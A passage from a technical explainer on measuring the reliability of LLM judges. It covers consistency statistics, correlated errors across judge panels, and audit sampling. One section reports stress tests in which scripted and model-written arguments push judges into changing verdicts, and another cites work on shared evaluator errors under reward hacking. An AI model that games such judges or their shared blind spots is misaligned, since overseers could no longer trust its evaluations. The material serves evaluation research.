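where θ̂ is the estimated quality of an item and σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate. If the estimates have a variance of 0.8 across items and an average uncertainty of 0.2, ρ is 0.8. A judge passes if ρ is at least 0.7.

Choi and colleagues tested seven judges, all old by now, at temperature zero: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. The judges marked summaries, dialogue, answers to users and generated images on 20 criteria. Only about 15 of the 140 combinations of judge and criterion met both thresholds, and none of those involved images. C_V was below 0.30 on most text criteria, but ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 on images.

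More detailed instructions usually made the marks steadier. When GPT-4o rated how natural a line of dialogue sounded, C_V fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for reasoning. But adding a request for reasoning to the detailed instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's average C_V on the dialogue criteria from 0.15 to 0.33, according to the conference slides by Choi and colleagues.

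### What a steady judge can still get wrong

Neither Phase 1 formula contains a reference label, so the argument about reversed labels applies here too. We can also reverse the marks, so that a second judge gives 5 where a good judge gives 1, 4 where the good judge gives 2, and so on. In the fitted model, every θ changes sign and the thresholds change to match, but all the variances stay the same. The two judges therefore have identical values of C_V and ρ, although one ranks every item backwards.

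A more realistic worry is a judge that is right on most items and makes the same mistake on the rest under every variant. The judge that passed the second-floor reply was not given the passage with the price range. A typo or a synonym in its instructions would not supply that passage, so the verdict would probably stay the same.

C_V can even miss verdicts that do change with the prompt. Suppose a judge grades four answers pass/fail under a lenient wording and a strict one. It fails only the worst answer under the lenient wording and passes only the best under the strict one, so the two middle answers change verdict. By symmetry, the estimated qualities are -a, 0, 0 and a, for some number a. The lenient wording produces the groups {-a} and {0, 0, a}, and the strict one produces {-a, 0, 0} and {a}. The average variance is the same for both, so C_V is zero even though half of the verdicts changed.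 The paper doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from the definition.

High marginal reliability isn't evidence of accuracy either. In Choi and colleagues' results, ρ was highest on images, at 0.80 to 0.96, but the judges' marks there barely correlated with human marks (-0.25 to 0.22). Phase 1 rejected all of these judges, but because of C_V, not ρ.

### Phase 2: does the judge match people?

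Phase 2 uses human marks and also has two measures. One is the range ratio. A rater's range is the median θ of the items they marked highest minus the median θ of the items they marked lowest, and the ratio divides the judge's range by the human range. A ratio near 1 means the judge and the human raters spread the items about equally widely.

The second measure is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of θ estimates, which is the smallest average distance the values in one set must move to turn it into the other. When both sets have the same number of values, we can calculate it by sorting each set and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank. Sorting discards information about which value belongs to which item.

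Two items are enough to show why this matters.

| | Human θ | Judge θ |
|---|---|---|
| Item A | -1 | +1 |
| Item B | +1 | -1 |

The judge prefers the worse item, so it is wrong about both items, and its correlation with the human raters is -1. But both sets contain one value of -1 and one of +1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0, which is a perfect result. Both ranges are 2, so the range ratio is 1, which is also perfect.

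This counterexample isn't in the paper, and its range ratio depends on how we read the definition. The formula appears to group the items by each rater's own marks, which gives a ratio of 1. If we grouped them by the human marks instead, the judge's range would be -2, and we would see the problem because the ratio would be -1. The slides define the ratio using the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), which also gives 1.

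The real results include milder cases. When Qwen3-30B judged the verbosity of answers in HelpSteer-2, a set of rated replies to users, its range ratio was 0.99, but its marks had a correlation of only 0.18 with human marks. Its Wasserstein distance, 0.53, was among the larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a Wasserstein distance of 0.56 when it judged whether dialogue used a given fact and a slightly better 0.49 when it judged the visual quality of edited images, but its correlation with human marks was 0.52 on the first task and 0.02 on the second.

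Phase 2 may also miss a judge that is too lenient. Choi and colleagues suggest that a large distance with a range ratio near 1 indicates a judge that is systematically more lenient or stricter than people. But suppose people give marks from 1 to 4 and the judge gives every item one mark more. If the researchers fit the model to each rater separately, as their description implies, the two sets of marks differ only in their category labels, so the estimates of θ are identical and the distance is 0.

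Choi and colleagues recognize that the two measures miss an important difference. Nearly all the range ratios were above 1 for both text and images, so the researchers also plotted each judge's θ against the human marks and calculated ordinary correlations. On text, the judges' estimates generally rose with the human marks, which suggests that judges and people were measuring much the same thing on different scales. On images they often didn't, which suggests the judges were responding to something else. These extra checks compare the same item across raters, so they would catch the reversed judge in the table, but they require human marks for every item they cover.

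### A reliability score that a perfect judge shares

Other statistics for evaluating judges without labels come from classical test theory, an older approach based on total scores. Zhu tested three of them on the checklist answers described earlier, where the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong.

One of the three, KR-20, measures how well the points on a checklist hang together. It is high when answers that get credit for one point tend to get credit for the others:

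KR-20 = K/(K - 1) × (1 - Σ p_j(1 - p_j)/s²),

where K is the number of points (ten here), p_j is the share of answers credited with point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. Zhu calculated it once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones. The results were 0.5223 and 0.5231. Anyone who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have to give a scorer that never errs the same grade.

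The data form a table with one row per answer and one column per checklist point. The analysis can measure how much the answers differ and how much the checklist points differ, but not how much judges differ, because there is only one judge with one prompt. The judge's errors therefore look like properties of the answers or the checklist. If the judge is too generous to a certain answer, that answer looks better than it is. If it credits a certain point to every answer, that point looks easy.

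The near-perfect match between the two values is partly a coincidence. Random errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470, but the judge's actual errors tended to occur together, which raised it again. So a judge's errors can lower or raise the coefficient, and errors that repeat within an answer can make a judge look more reliable.

The choice of answers affects KR-20 much more. In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 was about 0.01 when all the answers had the same expected quality and 0.68 when they differed widely. Two simulated judges with error rates of 10% and 20% had almost the same KR-20, 0.451 and 0.457, because the less accurate one graded a more varied set.

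The other two statistics apply when a team sets a pass mark. The dependability index compares how far the answers' true and observed scores lie from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result on the whole set. The table shows Zhu's results for a pass mark of five points.

| | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
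|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Decisions that match the answer key | 0.928 | 1 |

Two of the three label-free statistics rate the judge above a perfect scorer. Only the last row measures the judge's accuracy, and it needs the answer key. Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct verdicts, to show how much of its value comes from the answers. That takes labels too, and a team with labels can count the judge's errors directly.

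Zhu's numbers come from one judge and 180 constructed answers to 13 questions, so they are weak evidence of how large these effects are elsewhere. The argument about the missing variance doesn't depend on the numbers.

### Does low reliability mean a bad judge?

Choi and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they vary the prompt, so some of the variation in their data comes from the judge. Zhu acknowledges this but objects to their treating a low marginal reliability, ρ, as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". ρ also depends on how much the items differ. If the uncertainty is 0.25 and the items' qualities have a variance of 1, ρ is 0.80. If the same judge rates more similar items, with a variance of 0.25, ρ drops to 0.50, well below the threshold.

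Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. One of their criteria is whether a summary in SummEval is consistent with its article.

| Judge | ρ | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.61 |

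The threshold of 0.7 rejects the three judges that agree best with people and accepts the two that agree least. This may be because most of the summaries really are consistent. An accurate judge would then give most of them the same mark, leaving little variation in θ, while a judge that spread its marks more widely would get a higher ρ. On another criterion, the helpfulness of answers in HelpSteer-2, the judges with a higher ρ tended to agree more with people.

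The marking scale also affects ρ. When the researchers replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one for three of the dialogue criteria, ρ rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. A finer scale records the judge's opinion of each reply in more detail, whether or not that opinion is right.

To measure the judge's own contribution, Zhu proposes having it score the same answers under three paraphrased instructions and estimating how much the scores vary with the wording. Zhu has simulated this study but not run it with a real judge. In the simulation, the method worked even for a judge that never changes its verdict under a fixed prompt, although three wordings gave only a rough estimate. The study would show how much a result depends on the team's choice of wording, but it would not detect errors that the judge makes under all three wordings.

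### What consistency checks are good for

Consistency checks can rule judges out, and Phase 1 takes only four runs per item and no human work. If every item got the same mark under all four variants, the groups would be identical and C_V would be zero, so a value above zero means that some marks changed. If each item has one correct mark, some of those marks must be wrong.

On SummEval consistency, C_V was 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.05 for GPT-4o. A team choosing between them would have good reason to drop GPT-4o-mini before paying anyone to label summaries, and the human marks support that choice. Gemini's result on the same criterion shows why rejecting a judge based only on ρ is harder to defend.

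Choi and colleagues call Phase 1 a "minimal prerequisite" rather than proof of accuracy. They designed Phase 2 because a consistent judge may still disagree with people, like the thermometer in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook that always reads two degrees too high. A judge that passes a consistency check is therefore worth testing against labels, but the check can't replace that test.

### Comparing the judge with human graders

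The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, has a framework that starts from human grades. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit a regression to grades from people and LLM judges together. Like the graded response model, it assumes an underlying scale that thresholds divide into marks. An answer's position on that scale is

φ = β0 + β1(grader) + β2(model) + β3(question) + β4(grader, question),

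where β1 is the grader's general leniency, β2 reflects which model wrote the answer, β3 is how high the marks for a question tend to be, and β4 is how far a grader departs from its usual behavior on a particular question.

People and judges share the same thresholds here, so a judge that gives everyone an extra mark has a higher β1. Choi and colleagues' approach uses separate thresholds, which could hide that difference. Dubois and colleagues show why measuring it is useful in a simulated example where the graders' agreement is worse than chance. Removing each grader's general leniency makes agreement much higher, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in severity rather than noise.

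The term β4 comes closest to describing a consistent error. It is large for a given judge and question when the judge grades that question much more generously than the human graders do, even after allowing for the judge's general leniency. It is similar to γ, the judge's peculiarity on an item, but covers a whole question rather than a single answer. In the simulated example, two models answer each of four questions 25 times and every grader marks every answer, so one wrong verdict on one answer would barely affect β4.

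When the judge and the human graders disagree, the framework can't show which is right. It also needs human grades for the questions a team wants to check, and a judge's record on other tasks can't replace them. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, which introduces the method to a general audience, advises evaluating a judge on the specific task it will be used for. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they don't show how many human grades a team would need to find a real judge's consistent errors.

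## Do other judges or altered questions expose the error?

Repeated judging misses consistent errors because every run uses the same model and the same input. A team can use a different judge or alter the question, then check whether the verdict changes.

### The case for a second judge

Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that Llama3.1-70B also gave that wrong answer in every sample on only 9.6% of them. If two judges' errors overlapped this little, a second judge would disagree with most of the first one's consistent errors.

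The researchers used this result to build a better error detector. An ordinary probe is the small classifier described earlier, which reads the activations of the model that wrote the answer. The cross-model probe also passes the question and answer through a second model, called the verifier, and trains another probe on the verifier's activations. It then combines the two:

score = (1 - λ)s_M + λs_V,

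where s_M is the error score from the original model, s_V is the score from the verifier, and λ is a weight chosen on validation data.

Adding the verifier improved detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons. AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.08 when the researchers trained and tested the probes on the same question set, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they tested on a different set. For Qwen2.5-14B's answers to TriviaQA, for example, AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93.

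Some of the gain probably comes from using a stronger model rather than a different one. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the ordinary probe scored 0.825. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the score was 0.869, and the best weight was λ = 1, which ignores the original model. But a different model can add information without being a better one. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored only 0.813 by itself, yet raised the combined score to 0.845.

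Most teams use their judges through an API and can't read the activations, but they can get a verdict from another model. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organization, found that averaging the scores of several models from different providers consistently beat running one model several times. It also found that Anthropic's models give very similar judgments, so adding a second Anthropic model may not help much.

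### Nine judges, two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a less encouraging result. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and they tended to be wrong on the same ones.

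To measure this overlap, Kohli scored each verdict as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and calculated the correlation φ between the errors of every two judges. If k judges have equally variable errors and the same correlation φ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k - 1)φ times what it would be for independent judges. Dividing k by this factor gives the number of effective votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k - 1)φ).

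The average correlation was 0.391, so n_eff = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. By this measure, the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise n_eff above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those, so it was unanimously wrong on 29. On the other 22 of the 51 pairs, the judges chose different wrong labels, so their disagreement would still have alerted a reviewer. Judges can't disagree in this way on a pass/fail item, which has only one wrong verdict.

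The same figures also show why a panel is useful. At least one judge dissented on 251 of the 280 pairs that the majority got wrong, or 90%. But the judges also disagreed on many pairs that the majority got right. Reviewing every disagreement would mean labeling 681 pairs by hand, two-thirds of the set.

The overlap persisted when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature to 0.5, with n_eff staying between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first lowered n_eff to 1.94. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, n_eff was 1.99 even though the majority was right 92.7% of the time.

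Newer models and a larger panel made little difference. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three sets of sentence and story items as Kohli. The panel had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

Choosing a panel's judges carefully helped more than adding new ones. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced two of them with judges that ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements made the majority vote 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, because the judges they replaced had made the same errors as others on the panel. The researchers chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new items.

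### Why the estimates of overlap differ

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

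Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. When they graded models automatically, using one model's answers as the answer key, the scores of less accurate models were too high because any wrong answer they shared with that model counted as right. The method also underrated more accurate models, since it sometimes marked their right answers wrong.

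The studies define overlap differently, so these results don't contradict the 9.6% figure. Tan and colleagues count an overlap only if the second model consistently gives the same wrong answer as the first. Kim and colleagues leave out every question that either model got right. Kohli counts any verdict that differs from the most common human label.

To make Kohli's result easier to compare, we can calculate how often a second judge is also wrong on items the first judge gets wrong. If both have error rate p and their errors have correlation φ, this rate is p + φ(1 - p). With Kohli's average error rate of 32% and correlation of 0.39, it is 59%. Much of that overlap comes from the high error rate, since an independent judge would still be wrong on 32% of the first judge's errors. With a 5% error rate and the same correlation, the figure would be 42%.

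Overlap also depends on the number of possible wrong answers. Two wrong verdicts on a pass/fail item always match, so Tan and colleagues' figure probably understates the overlap we should expect between pass/fail judges.

Contested labels may also have inflated the overlap in Kohli's study. When people disagree about a pair of sentences, the most common label may be the more popular of two reasonable readings, and judges that all prefer the other reading will seem to share an error. But contested labels can't explain all of the overlap, because n_eff was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

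Shared errors are also more common in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 science questions from GPQA, but on none of 530 mathematics problems. According to the study, four of the six were genuine shared errors, in which the models applied the same convention or rule of thumb where it didn't fit. On a chemistry question about enthalpy of formation, for example, a shared assumption led all four models to the same wrong number.

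The overlap can be much higher for errors that a judge makes with high confidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took another kind of judge's 12 most confident errors on each of several data sets and gave those items to three LLM judges. On every data set but one, the LLM judges repeated at least 30 of 36 possible errors. Labels that departed from the wording of the criteria could explain this overlap, but not on HealthBench, a set of medical items, because the physicians who labeled it were unanimous on 11 of the 12. The sample contains only confident errors, so the overlap on other errors may be lower.

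### What agreement between two judges can hide

Two judges may share many errors because each makes a lot of them, or because they tend to err on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these two causes. In their study, models decide whether claims are true, and a false agreement occurs when two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

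FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 - p₁)p₂(1 - p₂)).

The first term is the overlap we would expect from independent errors. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Whatever the correlation, the rate must lie within these bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ - 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, their false agreement rate is 0.5%. In the worst case, the weaker model repeats every error of the better one, and the rate is 5%, ten times as high with the same accuracies. The correlation between their errors is then only 0.69, so even a correlation well below 1 can mean that the weaker model exposes none of the better model's errors.

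The same formula works for any two judges' errors. In the running example, a judge is wrong on 47 of 940 stable items. Suppose a second judge is also wrong on 5% of these items, and that the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel. The judges would then share about 20 errors. They would disagree on 54 items, and the first judge would be wrong on 27 of them. Reviewing these 54 items as well as the flip queue would raise the number of errors the team finds from 24 to 51, out of 71. The team would still miss the other 20, because both judges give the same wrong verdict on them.

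Gorbett and colleagues measured the overlap in errors among 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. They used the models' own yes/no answers and two types of probe that read verdicts from the models' activations. On average, disagreement between two models' probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

The probes produced fewer false agreements than the models' own answers. When the answers were adjusted to accept as many claims as the probes did, the false agreement rate was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for one type of probe. Almost all of this difference came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. Activations from one model also worked as well as activations from both for finding errors among the agreed claims. This is another reason to think that much of the benefit of Tan and colleagues'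 verifier came from its strength.

Pairing models from different families helped less than one might expect. The table gives averages over all pairs.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first type of probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second type of probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

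Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but it lowered false agreement with only one. Two of the five families had a single model each, and these weaker models appeared only in mixed-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse. Without these models, the false agreement rate with the second probe was 8.4% for both mixed-family and same-family pairs, so mixing families still had no benefit.

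The effect is small because only about half of the false agreement came from the formula's correlation term, and mixing families reduced that term only slightly. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team will learn more by testing a particular pair of judges on labeled items than by checking that they come from different companies. Kohli's results also support this, since the three most correlated pairs in that panel all combined judges from different families.

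### A check that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires labels, but we can detect some of it without them by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, even if we don't know which claim is false. The share of pairs where this happens is a minimum for the rate of false agreement.

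Suppose two models judge 100 of these pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check proves that the false agreement rate is at least 6%. The actual rate is 10%, because the check misses the other four pairs, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip. Here a flip means a change of verdict between repeats, so "reversed pair" is a clearer name.

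A reversed pair stays hidden because it contains no contradiction. The model accepts one claim and rejects its opposite, just as a model that knew the answer would. If we swapped the labels of the two claims, the same verdicts would be correct. Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can raise the guaranteed minimum without labels or further assumptions. They also prove that the only guaranteed maximum is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim, since every claim they agree on might be false.

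How much the check finds depends on the models. With the models' own answers, it caught 71% to 98% of false agreements, depending on the set of claims. But many of these models tended to answer "yes" to almost anything, which produces a lot of contradictions. With an adjustment for this tendency, the check caught 30% to 78%. With one type of probe, trained on both claims of each pair, it caught as little as 5% on one set. A model can answer consistently even when it is wrong, so finding few contradictions isn't evidence of accuracy.

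A team could adapt the check for a judge by asking about both "the reply contains an error" and "the reply contains no error". The judge that saw the second-floor reply without its source passages would probably reject the first statement and accept the second. Those answers form a reversed pair, so the check would miss the error. The check also requires that exactly one of the two statements be true. "Answer X is better" and "answer Y is better" are both false if the answers are equally good, so a judge that rejects both hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

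### Altering the question

Swapping the order of two answers tests whether a pairwise judge contradicts itself, and the evidence on position bias showed that this can reveal many errors that repeated judging misses. But the swap won't expose an error if the judge prefers the worse answer in both orders, perhaps because that answer is longer. Reordering also doesn't make judges independent of one another. Li and colleagues found that judges' errors remained associated after the order of the options changed.

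Paraphrasing the prompt can also reveal errors, but the results are harder to interpret. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, leaves paraphrases out of its basic stability tests because a small change in wording can alter what a policy requires. If a judge passes an answer under one wording and fails it under another, both verdicts might be right. A team would need to confirm that the two wordings mean the same thing before counting the change in verdict as an error.

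A third option is to argue with the judge. *Jagged Judges* tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, including safety, toxicity and the detection of AI-written text, using items likely to be borderline. The researchers first made changes that shouldn't matter, such as repeating the question, adding a random string to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments. The judges changed their verdicts in only 2% to 9% of these tests on average.

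The researchers then challenged each verdict over ten turns of conversation. Scripted challenges included mild doubt, a counter-argument and a false claim that three reviewers disagreed. In another test, a second model wrote new arguments in response to the judge. The scripted counter-argument changed between 2% and 44% of verdicts, depending on the task, and the second model's arguments changed 62% to 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge in the basic tests, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. A judge that is stable across repeats may therefore still change its verdict when challenged.

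On the tasks with correct labels, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the label, as did 70% of those caused by the second model. A team therefore shouldn't replace the judge's original verdict with the one it gives after an argument.

A changed verdict could still be a good reason to review an item. Suppose a judge is right on 75% of pass/fail items, and 60% of its changes under pressure turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Wrong verdicts make up 25% of the total but account for 40% of the changes, so they change twice as often as right ones. Whether a real judge behaves this way depends on its original accuracy, which a team can estimate only with labels. And if the pressure is strong enough to change most verdicts, the review queue will contain most of the items.

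*Jagged Judges* also compared simple ways to predict which verdicts would change under pressure. The best predictor was the size of the majority among the nine judges before anyone challenged them. Larger majorities went with fewer changes in all 84 comparisons, with an average rank correlation strength of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for consistency across repeats. But majority size predicts instability, which isn't the same as error. When all nine judges are wrong about an item, the majority is as large as it can be, so a team that reviewed the smallest majorities first would reach that item last.

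Adding information can reveal errors that reordering and rewording don't. In the second-floor example, the judge found the error once the researchers showed it the passage with the price range. To use this method, a team needs some idea of what evidence is missing. The method won't help a judge that has all the evidence but applies the wrong rule to it.

### Errors common to every judge

Comparing judges can't reveal an error that they all make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for judges that give scores. They write judge j's score for an answer as

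r_j = q + b_j + e_j,

where q is the answer's true quality, b_j is the judge's general leniency on that prompt, and e_j is its error on that particular answer.

If we add to the true quality q any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, and subtract h from every judge's error e_j, the score (q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) still equals q + b_j + e_j. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether some answers are better by h or every judge overrates them by h. For example, if three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, it might deserve an 8, or it might deserve a 5 and all three might be overrating it by 3.

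Disagreement between judges doesn't help either. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all judges share and an individual part u_j, and that these parts are independent. If J judges are equally lenient, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J - 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula. With nine judges, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.09, the variance of the average error is 1.01 but the expected disagreement is only 0.08. The judges nearly agree, and their average is still far off. Adding more judges reduces the individual part of the error but leaves the shared part unchanged, just as repeating one judge reduces variance but not bias.

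According to the proof, a team can identify the shared error only if it makes further assumptions about the judges or has an external measure of quality.

The Dawid–Skene method estimates judges' error rates from their patterns of agreement, using the common assumption that their errors are independent given the correct label. When judges share an error, their agreement wrongly counts as evidence that they are right. On Kohli's main set of sentence pairs, the method was 70.7% accurate, slightly below the 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit for false agreement. On claims about movie reviews, the actual rate exceeded the estimated limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

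A stronger LLM judge used as an external measure also makes errors. Afrin and Shihab show that if we measure the other judges against it, its random errors look exactly like an error that all of them share. Two external measures solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Independence is more plausible if the two measures work differently, for example if one is a program that checks the final answer and the other is a held-out judge.

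Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and -0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, the estimate of shared error can therefore depend heavily on which model a team chooses as its standard. If no program can check the answers, the team needs people to label some of the items, including ones on which every judge agrees.

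## How does a random audit sample work beside a flip queue?

If people must label some items on which every verdict agrees, the simplest fair way to choose them is at random. Reviewers use the flip queue to correct errors. They will correct few by labeling a random audit sample, but the sample lets the team estimate how many errors the queue misses.

### How rich in errors is the queue?

Unstable answers are wrong more often than stable ones, but the size of the difference varies. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of questions where at least 80% of its runs agreed, and the figures imply an error rate of about 65% on the rest. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two rates were 36% and roughly five in six, though the second group had only about six questions. In Kohli's panel, the majority was also wrong more often when the judges disagreed, on 37% of split pairs compared with 9% of unanimous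 ones.

In these three cases, the unstable or disputed answers were about 1.4 to 4 times as likely to be wrong as the others. Flipped items in the running example are eight times as likely to be wrong, so the example makes the queue look more effective than these cases do. Part of the reason is that these test sets are hard. If 48% of stable answers are wrong, unstable ones can't be much more than twice as likely to be wrong. The ratio may be higher on easier work, but a team can only find out by labeling both stable and unstable items.

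### Sixty stable items

In the running example, the team reviews all 60 flipped items and finds 24 errors. Suppose a program then draws 60 of the 940 stable items at random, and the reviewers label those too. Since 47 of the stable items are wrong, the sample will contain three errors on average. If it contains exactly three, the estimated number of errors in the whole set is

24 + 940 × 3/60 = 71.

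By this estimate, the queue caught 34% of the errors. Correcting the three new ones barely changes the judge's results, but the team now has evidence that most of the errors are outside the queue.

The evidence is rough, because three is a small count. To get an exact interval, take each possible number M of wrong stable items and calculate the chance that a random 60 would contain x of them:

P(x) = C(M, x) × C(940 - M, 60 - x) / C(940, 60),

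where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A value of M stays in the 95% interval if the chance of three or more errors and the chance of three or fewer are both at least 2.5%. The values that pass run from 11 to 128. The whole set therefore contains between 35 and 152 errors, and the queue caught somewhere between 16% and 69% of them. That is a wide range, but before the audit the number of stable errors could have been anything from 0 to 940.

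A random sample can contain no errors even when some of the stable items are wrong. If 44 of the 940 stable items were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about 5% of the time. An error-free sample of 60 therefore rules out error rates above roughly 4.7% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of items reviewed. With the 47 errors in the example, the sample would be error-free about one time in 24, and a team that concluded there were no errors would overlook two-thirds of its mistakes.

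### How many reviews are enough?

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, a team needs about

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 - p)/d²

random reviews from a very large batch. For p = 5% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 456. Fewer are enough when the batch is small, because the sample then covers a good part of it. For 940 stable items the number is n₀/(1 + (n₀ - 1)/940), or 307.

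| Stable items reviewed | Errors expected | Margin, 940 stable items | Margin, very large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | ±5.3 points | ±5.5 points |
| 150 | 7.5 | ±3.2 points | ±3.5 points |
| 300 | 15 | ±2.0 points | ±2.5 points |
| 620 | 31 | ±1.0 point | ±1.7 points |

The margins for small samples are approximate. For example, three errors in 60 is a rate of 5%, but the exact interval extends much further above 5% than below it.

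Three hundred reviews is a lot for a batch of 1,000, but a team can spread them out. If it grades 1,000 new items every week and reviews 60 of the stable ones, after five weeks it will have 300 reviews, enough to estimate the average error rate to within about 2.4 points. This works only if the judge, the prompt and the mix of items stay much the same. A new model version behind the same name could change the error rate halfway through, and the average would not match the rate for either version.

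Many teams need only a rough estimate. If a stable error rate of 20% would make a judge unusable, 60 reviews will usually reveal it, because they would turn up about 12 errors. But 60 reviews are too few to tell a rate of 4% from one of 6%.

### Giving every item a chance

The paired design is a special case of a more general rule. Give each item i a probability π_i of review, let a random draw decide which items the reviewers see, and count each error they find as 1/π_i errors:

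estimated errors = sum of 1/π_i over the wrong items found.

A wrong item adds 1/π_i with probability π_i and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1. The estimate is therefore right on average as long as no probability is zero. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. In the running example, flipped items have π = 1, so each error among them counts once. Stable items have π = 60/940, so each error found among them counts as 15.7 errors.

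The rule fails if stable items have zero probability of being reviewed. The 47 wrong ones then never add to the estimate, which stays at 24 no matter how many batches the team reviews.

A tiny probability of review removes this bias but makes the estimate very erratic. When the draws are independent, each wrong item adds (1 - π_i)/π_i to the variance. The standard error is about 26 errors at the rate in the example, and it would be 68 if the team reviewed only 1% of stable items. In 62% of batches, the reviewers would then find no stable errors and report a total of 24. In the rest, they would report 124, 224 or more. These totals average 71, though none of them is close to it.

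The best way to divide a fixed number of reviews between the flip queue and the random sample depends on whether the team mainly wants to fix errors or count them. The table compares several splits for the running example, with figures calculated from standard sampling formulas.

| Reviews | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 flipped, no stable | 24 | No valid estimate |
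| 60 flipped, 60 stable | 27 | 26 |
| 120 at random from all 1,000 | 9 | 22 |
| 15 flipped, 105 stable | 11 | 20 |

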